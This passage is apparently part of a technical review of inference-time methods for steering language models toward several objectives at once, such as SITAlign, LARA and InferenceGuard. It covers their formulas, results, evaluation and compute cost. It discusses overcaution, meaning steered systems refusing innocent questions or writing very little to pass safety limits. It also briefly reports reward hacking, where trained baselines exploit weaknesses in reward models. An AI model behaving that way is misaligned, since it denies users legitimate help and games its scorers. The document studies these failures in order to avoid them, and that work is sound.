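Each threshold gets its own multiplier. For any given multipliers, the best p is the basic steering rule with Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + λ₃Q₃ + … as the reward. The right multipliers are the non-negative numbers that minimise the *dual* function:

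β log E_p₀[exp((Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + …) / β)] − (λ₂t₂ + …)

The slope of this function in λ_i is the steered average of Q_i minus t_i. At the minimum, each limited objective's average either equals its threshold or exceeds it. If it exceeds the threshold, its multiplier λ_i is zero and the objective no longer influences the text.

Solving this problem for every token would be slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation that takes one step. The printed formula mistakenly approximates the normalising constant instead of its logarithm. With one threshold and β = 1, it divides the shortfall (t minus the average forecast) by the average squared forecast, when it should divide by the variance. Suppose the forecasts average −14 with a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is −12. Dividing by the variance gives λ = 0.5, which raises the average to −12 if the forecasts are normally distributed. The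 printed formula gives λ = 0.01, which leaves the average almost unchanged.

The theory consists of two bounds on how far SITAlign falls short of the ideal solution. The first assumes perfect multipliers and covers the error in the forecasts and the resulting distribution. The second covers the error in the multipliers, but it depends on their largest possible size, so it doesn't tighten as the approximation improves. Both bounds apply to a total that combines the primary reward with the shortfalls, weighted by the multipliers. In that total, a high reward can offset a missed threshold, so neither bound limits how far an answer can fall below a threshold.

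### What SITAlign's win rates mean

The experiments maximised helpfulness with a minimum for harmlessness, helpfulness with a minimum for humour, and summary quality with a minimum for faithfulness. GPT-4 compared each steered answer with one from a baseline model, and the *win-tie rate* is the share of prompts on which it judged the steered answer at least as good. The thresholds were set to target a win-tie rate of 50% on the objective with the minimum.

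On the harmlessness task, SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, and on the humour task it was about 10% higher. MOD did better on the objectives that had a minimum, so it might have matched SITAlign on helpfulness if helpfulness had been given more weight. A fairer test would adjust MOD's weights until it also had a 50% win-tie rate on harmlessness, then compare helpfulness.

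The 50% target is also a weak safety requirement, because it allows the steered answer to be less harmless than the baseline's on half the prompts. Raising the threshold improved the objective it applied to at first, then had little further effect on it, while helpfulness fell.

SITAlign takes a lot of compute to run because it gets its forecasts from Transfer-Q, the slow method that Xu and colleagues compared with GenARM. With ten candidates at each position, it has to complete the text at least 1,000 times to produce a 100-token answer.

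### LARA: from a safety budget to one score

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, avoid solving for a multiplier at every token. Their method, LARA, finds one multiplier in advance and uses it for every prompt. It starts from a reward r for helpfulness, a cost c that is higher for more harmful answers, and a budget τ for the average cost:

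maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

The averages run over prompts as well as answers. For a fixed λ, the solution is the basic rule with the combined score r − λc. What remains is to choose the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

g(λ) = β · E_x[log E_p₀[exp((r − λc) / β)]] + λτ

The slope of g is τ minus the average cost after steering. Its second derivative is the average variance of the cost divided by β, and is never negative. Raising λ therefore never raises the average cost in the exact solution, so a binary search can find the λ at which the average cost meets the budget. If steering by helpfulness alone already meets the budget, λ is zero.

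To calibrate λ, Chittepu and colleagues had the frozen model write 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and scored them all once. They then tried different values of λ, weighting each answer by exp((r − λc) / β) and computing the weighted average cost, which required no new answers. They repeated this search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts, which took about two minutes, and used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values as a cautious estimate. Any decoder can then use r − λc as its reward.

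The method tracked the budget well in a test with Llama-3.2-3B and best-of-20 selection. The last column converts each multiplier to the weight that harmlessness would have in a weighted sum:

| Budget for average cost | λ | Measured average cost | Equivalent weight on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 | 0 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 | 0.06 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 | 0.38 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 | 0.62 |
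| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 | 0.95 |
| −5.00 | Impossible to meet | – | – |

Equal steps in the budget require very unequal steps in the weight. Someone adjusting the weight by hand would have trouble guessing that weights of 0.38 and 0.95 correspond to budgets only half a point apart. The sharp rise in λ is also a sign that the frozen model has few safer answers left.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ approaches the right value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow. But their bound is far too loose to show that 20 answers are enough, and the measured costs in the table are much better evidence of that. Even if rewards, costs and λ never exceed 1 in size and β is 1, the part of the bound due to having only 20 answers is about 345, while the average cost can't exceed 1.

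The theory applies to complete answers drawn at random from the steered distribution. Best-of-20 instead takes the highest-scoring answer, so it matches the theory only approximately, and token-level decoding adds a further approximation. Calibration also depends on the prompts, so if real users ask more dangerous questions than those in the calibration set, answers steered with the same λ can exceed the budget.

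### LARA's results

Separate reward and cost models scored the answers to 1,024 test prompts. Best-of-20 with the calibrated λ of 0.6 gave the best trade-off of the methods that leave the model frozen. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, which retrains the model, and competitive on harmlessness. Safe RLHF, another retraining method, did best overall. With λ = 0 the answers were very harmful, while λ = 2 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. The token-level methods were less helpful than the unsteered model.

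When GPT-4o-mini judged the same comparison, best-of-20 scored about the same at all three values of λ. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality, since its ratings of the two correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. That is plausible, but changing λ may also have affected the scoring models' scores more than it affected anything a reader would notice in the answers. People would have to read the answers to find out.

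### Limits that every answer must meet

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of limit directly. Its method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer its own safety budget and tracks how much remains as the text grows. Safety costs are never negative, so an answer that exceeds its budget can't get back within it, and InferenceGuard gives it a large penalty. A small trained network predicts which partial answers will finish within budget.

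With a limit of 10 on each answer's cost, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers within the limit when steering Alpaca-7B and 100% when steering Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training. Methods that used a multiplier could keep the average cost reasonable, but none met the limit reliably. They also restricted already safe answers more than necessary, which made those answers less helpful. The "almost surely" in the title refers to a theorem about an ideal solution. The practical search can fall short of that solution, as it did for the 9% of Alpaca-7B's answers that exceeded the limit.

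A multiplier can still enforce a limit on individual answers if the cost depends only on whether an answer fails. For example, the cost c could be 1 for an answer with conciseness below 0.5 and 0 for any other. A then scores 0.95 − λ and B scores 0.80, so B scores higher whenever λ is above 0.15. A LARA budget of 0.05 then means that at most 5% of answers may fail, which is much easier to interpret than an average cost of −4.

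### Hard checks before soft scores

Ordinary software can test some limits without a reward model. *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection* (Ramesh and Huang, 2026) describes a selection method that uses such tests. One model writes several complete candidates, and the software discards any that fail a hard check. It converts the remaining evidence, such as test results and ratings from other models, to scores between 0 and 1. It then adds the weighted logarithms of these scores and picks the candidate with the highest total. A separate model sets the weights after reading the task but not the candidates.

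The printed formula wrongly subtracts the logarithms of the safety scores, which would reward an answer for nearly breaking a safety rule. The accompanying explanation describes a penalty, which requires adding the logarithms.

Ramesh and Huang tested the method on four tasks, with two to four candidate-writing models on each. The last column shows how much the combined result changed compared with simply using the first candidate:

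| Task | Hard checks | Test cases | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code (CWEval) | Code parses, imports and runs | 25 | +0.01 to +0.12 |
| Robot plans (LIBERO) | Valid format, real objects, reachable positions | 15 | −0.07 to +0.07 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | Code parses, imports and runs | 150 | +0.18 to +0.21 |
| Questions about documents (HotpotQA) | Well-formed answer, citations exist, answer type fits | 50 | −0.02 to +0.21 |

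The gains depended on how weak the first candidate was. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that were both correct and supported rose from 0.58 to 0.79 with gpt-oss-20B, whose first answers were often wrong or malformed. With three other models, whose first answers scored between 0.74 and 0.80, the change was between −0.02 and +0.03.

The largest gain on a single objective was in the safety of Qwen3-Coder's code, which rose from 0.66 to 0.94. Part of this gain may come from the method abstaining on 16% of these tasks, because the scoring counted each abstention as safe but not functional. CWEval's own test suites also supplied some of the scores used for selection, so the results reflect selection with unusually good tests.

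Setting the weights for each task brought no measurable benefit over equal weights. Candidates that passed the hard checks had such similar soft scores that changing the weights rarely changed the winner. On LiveCodeBench, choosing the candidate that passed the most available tests worked better than using the full blend of scores. But the hard checks alone weren't enough on the main robot test, where a random choice among the plans that passed scored 0.73, below the first plan's 0.80.

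These findings may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Code can be both correct and secure, but a more helpful explanation often has to be longer, so the weights may matter more in conversation. Software can count words or check citations, but it can't test helpfulness in a comparable way. Ramesh and Huang acknowledge that for purely open-ended tasks, their method has no hard checks left and relies on model ratings.

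### When nothing passes

Strict limits can leave no acceptable answer to choose from. Suppose five limits each independently rule out half of the frozen model's answers. Only one answer in 32 passes them all, so a batch of 16 contains no acceptable answer about 60% of the time.

The builder has to decide in advance what the system does when no candidate meets the limit. Ramesh and Huang's method abstains and leaves the next step to the surrounding system. In one test, they told Qwen3-Coder which checks its code had failed and let it revise once. Abstentions fell from 16% to 4%, mostly because the model added missing imports, and the combined score for correctness and security rose from 0.75 to 0.85. InferenceGuard instead samples again, blocking tokens that appeared at the same positions in failed attempts. If the limit is only a preference, such as a word count, the software can return the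 candidate that comes closest to meeting it.

A missed limit on an average can be harder to notice. SITAlign's one-step formula returns a multiplier even when no mixture of the candidate tokens can reach the threshold, so the software should compare the steered average with the threshold and record any shortfall.

### Thresholds on scores that mean little

How meaningful a threshold is depends on the score it is applied to. Ramesh and Huang convert soft scores with hand-chosen formulas and no labelled examples, so a score of 0.8 doesn't show that an answer is acceptable. Chittepu and colleagues set a cost budget of −4 for Llama, whose answers already had low costs, and 0.8 for Qwen, which needed a looser limit. Budgets chosen this way reflect what each model can achieve rather than how much harm is acceptable.

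A higher score is sometimes worse. In an early robot experiment, Ramesh and Huang found that smoother movements were less safe because they gave the controller less time to settle. A minimum for smoothness would have excluded some of the safer plans.

Small scoring errors matter most near the threshold. B's conciseness is exactly 0.50, so if the scorer is equally likely to err in either direction, B fails a threshold of 0.5 half the time. The software then usually picks C, and helpfulness drops from 0.80 to 0.62. Maximising the primary objective also favours answers whose other scores are barely high enough, including bad answers that the scorer has overrated. To set a threshold, the builder should have people label a sample of answers as acceptable or unacceptable, then find the score above which few are unacceptable. The builder should repeat this check on answers the finished system selects,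 because those cluster near the threshold.

### When refusing is the easiest way to pass

A refusal meets almost any safety minimum. If every useful candidate scores below the minimum, a refusal may be the only one left, even when the question was innocent and an alarming word lowered the scores. Very short answers have the same advantage when safety penalties add up over the text. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, the token-by-token method ARGS often stayed within the safety limit by writing very little, and its helpfulness scores were very poor.

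A multiplier on the safety score can make a model too cautious even when more useful answers are safe enough. Suppose a full answer scores 0.80 for helpfulness and 0.90 for safety, while a vaguer one scores 0.70 and 0.98. If the safety score is multiplied by anything above 1.25 and added to helpfulness, the vaguer answer has the higher total. With a minimum safety score of 0.85 instead, both answers qualify, and the full answer is chosen because it is more helpful.

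The minimum works here only because the full answer meets it. A builder should test the system on harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and count the refusals. Lowering the minimum for every question would reduce refusals but also admit more harmful answers. If there are too many refusals, it is better to first correct the scorer's mistakes on innocent questions, or to generate more candidates so that a useful answer is more likely to pass.

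## Checking whether the result is balanced, and what it costs

A change that repairs one objective can damage another, so a builder needs a test that covers all of them, with at least two controls. One is the model that writes the candidates, run without steering. In Swiss-Knife, this is the drafter. The unsteered model is surprisingly hard to beat. In the Swiss-Knife experiments, its harmonic mean was 0.750, higher than that of all four earlier methods that Karmakar and colleagues tested: best-of-7 (0.742), rewarded soups (0.708), ARGS (0.685) and MOD (0.474). Without this control, best-of-7 would have looked like a sensible second choice.

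The other control is the same model with the objectives listed in its prompt. This takes almost no extra compute, and with larger models it achieved most of MATO's improvement.

### Running the test

The builder runs the system on the same prompts at several weight settings. For three objectives, Karmakar and colleagues used seven settings: each objective alone, each pair weighted equally, and all three weighted equally. Chen and colleagues used 31, and describe the single-objective settings as natural sanity checks. If answers don't improve on an objective that has all the weight, finer adjustments to the weights won't help.

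Running the unsteered model once per setting shows how much of the variation is noise, because the objective weights don't affect that model. In the Swiss-Knife study, its quality score still ranged from 0.668 to 0.717 across the seven runs. With 120 prompts per setting, a difference of 0.03 between two settings could easily be noise.

Averaging a balance measure over all weight settings can penalise a method for following uneven weights. With all the weight on harmlessness, rewarded soups reached 0.998 for safety but only 0.408 for quality, so its harmonic mean was 0.543. At equal weights, its harmonic mean was 0.763, slightly above the unsteered model's 0.753. It is better to measure balance at the weights people will use, and to use extreme settings only to check that the system responds to the weights.

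The results should list every objective separately, along with the refusal rate. Swiss-Knife refused 27.5% of prompts and the unsteered model 29.9%. A third of the prompts came from a dataset designed to test harmlessness, so many of those refusals may have been appropriate. Separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless questions would show whether a system has become too cautious.

Averages also need a count of failures beside them. *MATO* reports the share of answers that scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four of a user's preferences:

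| Frozen model | No preferences given | Preferences in the prompt | OPAD | MATO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14% | 19% | 25% | 27% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21% | 31% | 36% | 39% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 73% |

With Qwen3-8B, MATO's average preference score was 4.30 out of 5, yet a quarter of its answers still failed at least one preference.

Rare failures take many prompts to detect. If none of 120 answers falls below a minimum, the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%. With 1,000 prompts and no failures, the limit drops to about 0.3%. (In both cases the limit is roughly three divided by the number of prompts, at 95% confidence.)

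Repeated answers to one prompt add less information than answers to new prompts. Karmakar and colleagues compared 840 pairs of answers for most methods, but these came from 120 prompts, each answered at seven settings of the weights. Since the weights barely changed Swiss-Knife's output, its seven answers to each prompt are close to repeat samples. The reported p-values, all below 10⁻¹⁴, therefore probably overstate the certainty. The builder can get a fairer margin of error by resampling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's answers together.

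### Choosing the judge

A model that supplied the steering scores shouldn't also judge the result. The judge should score each objective in a separate call. The wording of its prompt also matters. For example, Son and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore length and to score harmlessness independently of helpfulness.

Even a good judge's scores are noisy. When the judge in the Swiss-Knife study scored the same set of answers twice, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.984 for harmfulness but only 0.268 for helpfulness, and an answer's helpfulness score changed by 0.167 on average. Averaging over hundreds of answers largely removes random errors of this size, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias. Swiss-Knife's drafter, scorers and judge are all Qwen2.5 models, so the judge may score answers higher for traits these models share. The main comparison in *MATO* carries less of this risk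 because its judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, come from different families than the Qwen and Llama models they scored.

People should still read some of the answers, starting with those on which the judge and the steering scores disagree most.

### Why published rankings disagree

MOD's ranking varies widely between studies. It came last in the Swiss-Knife comparison and did worse than equal-weight block selection in the RMOD experiments. In the CAGE experiments, however, it came slightly ahead of GenARM and PARM. PARM's ranking varies too. The next table shows how far each method's HV was above or below GenARM's in three studies that used the same dataset and frozen models:

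| Study | MOD (7B) | PARM (7B) | PARM (65B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | −9% | +14% | +6% |
| *UniARM* | −9% | +12% | +8% |
| Chen and colleagues | +3% | −7% | −15% |

The Swiss-Knife result for MOD, a harmonic mean of 0.474, is weak evidence against the method because it may come from a faulty implementation. When one objective has all the weight, MOD and rewarded soups both reduce to the copy tuned for that objective, so they should score about the same if they use the same copies. With all the weight on helpfulness, MOD scored 0.363 for quality and rewarded soups scored 0.714. With all the weight on honesty, the scores were 0.326 and 0.700. MOD's safety score also stayed between 0.990 and 0.993 at every setting, as if the weights had no effect. Either the two methods used different copies or something went wrong in running MOD.

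MOD had two disadvantages in the RMOD experiments. It wrote a single answer, while block selection chose among 16 candidates at every step. It also combined copies of the model tuned with GRPO, and the GRPO model trained on both rewards had moved very far from the original. If the copies MOD used had moved as far, the guarantee that Shi and colleagues proved for MOD would be very loose. A fairer test would choose the best of several MOD answers, using about as much computation as block selection.

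Descriptions of the baselines can also be wrong. The main text of Chen and colleagues describes MOD as combining models in parameter space, which is how rewarded soups works. Their appendix describes a weighted sum of the models' outputs, based on MOD's official code, so the experiment probably used the right method. *MATO* describes MOD correctly but cites a paper on decoding-time realignment instead of the MOD paper. Checking the code would help anyone reproducing these comparisons.

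The choice of weight settings also affects HV. In the main test, Chen and colleagues varied the weight on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.8, and CAGE's HV was 261. When they used steps of 0.2 at the same steering strength, its HV was at least 313. This increase of about 20% probably came mostly from the different weights, and it is larger than any difference in the table above. Lin and colleagues used 11 settings, longer answers and more prompts, any of which could have affected their ranking.

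Chen and colleagues don't state their reference point for HV, and a different one could also change the order. But the reference point can't explain the differences in MIP, which doesn't use one. For PARM with the 7B model, Lin and colleagues measured an MIP of 2.59 and Chen and colleagues measured 0.502. The weights, the reward scales or the generated answers must have differed. The two sets of scores can't be ranked together, even though the dataset, frozen model and name of the measure are the same. Someone choosing between GenARM and PARM will learn more by running both on a few hundred of their own prompts.

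Many of these comparisons also use related models for steering and scoring, as RMOD's main test did. Chen and colleagues used the same pair of public reward models to assign the initial rewards and to run the final evaluation. An independent judge can give different results. When GPT-4o was the judge, RMOD's lead over equal weights was small enough to be due to chance.

None of these comparisons used human raters, and none steered a current frontier model. Son and colleagues used Gemma-2 with 2 billion parameters, and Karmakar and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion. The largest steered model, Alpaca-65B, derives from a model released in 2023. *MATO* used the most recent models, ranging from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B. Stronger models follow written preferences better, which may leave less for steering to improve. Their candidate responses may also include more good compromises,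 which would help every selection method.

### When higher scores stop meaning better answers

Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours candidates that the scorer has overrated. Karmakar and colleagues, citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), note that the score used for optimisation diverges from the true reward as optimisation increases.

Suppose quality and scoring error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The best-scoring of 16 candidates then has a score about 2.5 units above average, where one unit is the standard deviation of quality. Half of that lead, about 1.25 units, is real quality, and the rest is scoring error. The best-scoring of two candidates has a quality only 0.4 units above average. Ordinary random error therefore inflates the winning score, but it doesn't make additional candidates harmful.

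Real harm comes when the scorer consistently overrates one kind of bad answer. Suppose one answer in 20 is a vague refusal that the harmlessness scorer always ranks first. Choosing the top-ranked answer then gives a vague refusal 10% of the time with two candidates and 56% of the time with 16.

Each added objective brings another scorer that can overrate answers. If three scorers each overrate a different 5% of answers, a batch of 16 contains at least one overrated answer 93% of the time. A weighted sum gives some protection, since an answer overrated by one scorer still needs reasonable scores from the others to be selected. It also averages out some of the scorers' independent errors, which a worst-case rule doesn't.

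The best-of-K results from Son and colleagues fit this pattern. The table adds smaller batches to the 16-candidate results, again showing the worst-case win rate according to GPT-4o:

| Rule for choosing | 2 candidates | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case reward | 53.5% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 52.6% |
| Equal weights | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.3% | 57.0% |
| Harmlessness only | 52.3% | 52.7% | 51.6% | 51.1% |
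| Helpfulness only | 54.9% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 58.5% |

In every row, the average score used for selection must rise as candidates are added. The judged win rate improves clearly only when helpfulness counts directly toward the choice, either alone or in the equal-weight sum. The declines in the other two rows are about the size of the standard error, 1.5 points, so they don't prove that extra candidates made the answers worse. Still, going from 2 to 16 candidates brought no visible benefit under either rule.

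Choosing block by block can move the output much further from the frozen model than choosing once. With 16 candidates and equal weights, Son and colleagues put the KL divergence from the frozen model at no more than 2.9 for 256-token blocks and 28.1 for 16-token blocks. The shorter blocks raised the worst-case reward from 0.71 to 1.12. However, when GPT-4o judged the responses, equal-weight block selection had a win rate of 57.6%, barely above the 57.0% for best-of-16. The comparison isn't exact, because best-of-16 used the reward models themselves instead of value functions, but much of the extra reward seems not to have affected GPT-4o's judgments.

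Training toward imperfect scores has the same problem. *MATO* reports that its trained baselines, including MOD, were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without giving meaningful answers.

A builder can check saved answers for over-optimisation by selecting from 2, 4, 8 and then 16 candidates per prompt and comparing the steering score with an independent judge's score for each objective. If the steering score keeps rising after the judge's score has levelled off, the extra candidates only add computation. If the judge's score falls, the steering scorer needs fixing, and reading the selected answers will usually show what it overrates.

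### How much slower generation becomes

Raw speeds from different studies aren't comparable because the models and hardware differ, so the slowdown relative to a baseline in the same study is more useful. In the table, the baseline is a single tuned model for MATO and OPAD, and the unsteered model for the others.

| Method | Study | Seconds per 100 tokens | Baseline | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
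| RMOD, 16 candidates | Son and colleagues | 3.28 | 0.32 | 10.3× |
| Equal weights, block by block | Son and colleagues | 3.14 | 0.32 | 9.8× |
| Best-of-16 | Son and colleagues | 1.0 | 0.32 | 3.1× |
| Swiss-Knife, three scorers | Karmakar and colleagues | 46.9 | 4.1 | 11.5× |
| Swiss-Knife, one scorer | Karmakar and colleagues | 20.7 | 4.1 | 5.1× |
| MOD | Karmakar and colleagues | 12.4 | 4.1 | 3.0× |
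| MATO | *MATO* | 16 | 5 | 3.2× |
| OPAD | *MATO* | 10 | 5 | 2.0× |

The slowdown depends on more than the number of candidates. Best-of-16 generates 16 times as much text but takes only about three times as long, because a graphics processor can generate the candidates in parallel. Block selection generates the same amount but stops every 16 tokens to score the candidates and continue from the best one. These interruptions probably account for most of the gap between 1.0 and 3.14 seconds. RMOD's search for new weights adds only the last 0.14 seconds.

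Block selection can still feel faster to a user because the first text appears sooner. At these speeds, RMOD would finish its first 16 tokens in about half a second, while Best-of-16 can't show anything until the whole answer is done, which would take 2.6 seconds for 256 tokens. RMOD would take 8.4 seconds to finish an answer of that length.

Swiss-Knife's generation time depends mainly on the number of scorers. It generates 4.83 tokens per second with one scorer and 2.13 with three, compared with 24.5 for the unsteered model. Each additional scorer therefore adds about 0.13 seconds per token, and a fourth would reduce the speed to roughly 1.7 tokens per second. MOD slows generation threefold, as one would expect from running three tuned copies.

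MATO needs an extra run of the frozen model for each objective. Running the prompts in parallel reduces the time per token from 0.16 seconds to between 0.12 and 0.15. Replacing its 80 refinement steps with the equivalent single formula should save more time.

The solver takes most of CAGE's time. Chen and colleagues measured 14.3 seconds per prompt for PARM, 22.3 for GenARM and 67.0 for CAGE. CAGE runs the same three models as GenARM, so the solver accounts for about 45 of the 67 seconds. Chen and colleagues suggest that starting each search from the previous token's solution might reduce the solver's time.

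Slow generation also makes testing take longer. CAGE took 18.6 hours to answer 1,000 prompts at one weight setting, far longer than it took to train its two reward models. Eight settings would take about 149 hours, so it makes sense to rule out weak designs on a small set of prompts before running the full test.

### When training is cheaper

Training takes a fixed amount of time, while steering adds time to every token. If both use the same hardware, dividing the training time by the time a trained model saves per token gives the number of tokens after which training takes less time overall.

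RiC, one of the trained baselines in *MATO*, tunes a single model that takes the objectives' weights in its prompt. Training took 3.4 hours, and the model then generates a token in 0.05 seconds, compared with 0.16 for MATO. This faster generation offsets the training time after about 111,000 tokens, or some 220 answers of 500 tokens each. MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each weighting by reinforcement learning, took 143.8 hours to train and needs about 9,400 such answers to offset that time. MOD took 131.4 hours and still has to run several models to generate text, so it needs nearly 24,000 answers.

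These figures measure only speed. The trained methods generally scored below MATO in the same study, and they would need more training for each new objective. RiC's speed still makes it worth testing when the objectives are few and stable and the model is heavily used. Training is much less practical when every user has different preferences.

Distillation can keep most of the benefit of a slow steering method. The distilled version of RMOD, which GPT-4o scored only slightly below RMOD, runs at the unsteered model's speed of 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens. Producing its 16,000 training answers would take about 37 hours at RMOD's measured speed if every answer ran to 256 tokens. Each later answer of that length saves 7.6 seconds, so the distilled model makes up for those hours after about 17,700 answers, plus however many it takes to make up for the tuning time. A service that produces 1,000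 such answers a day would reach that point in about three weeks, but a team that revises its objectives every week would have to start again before then.
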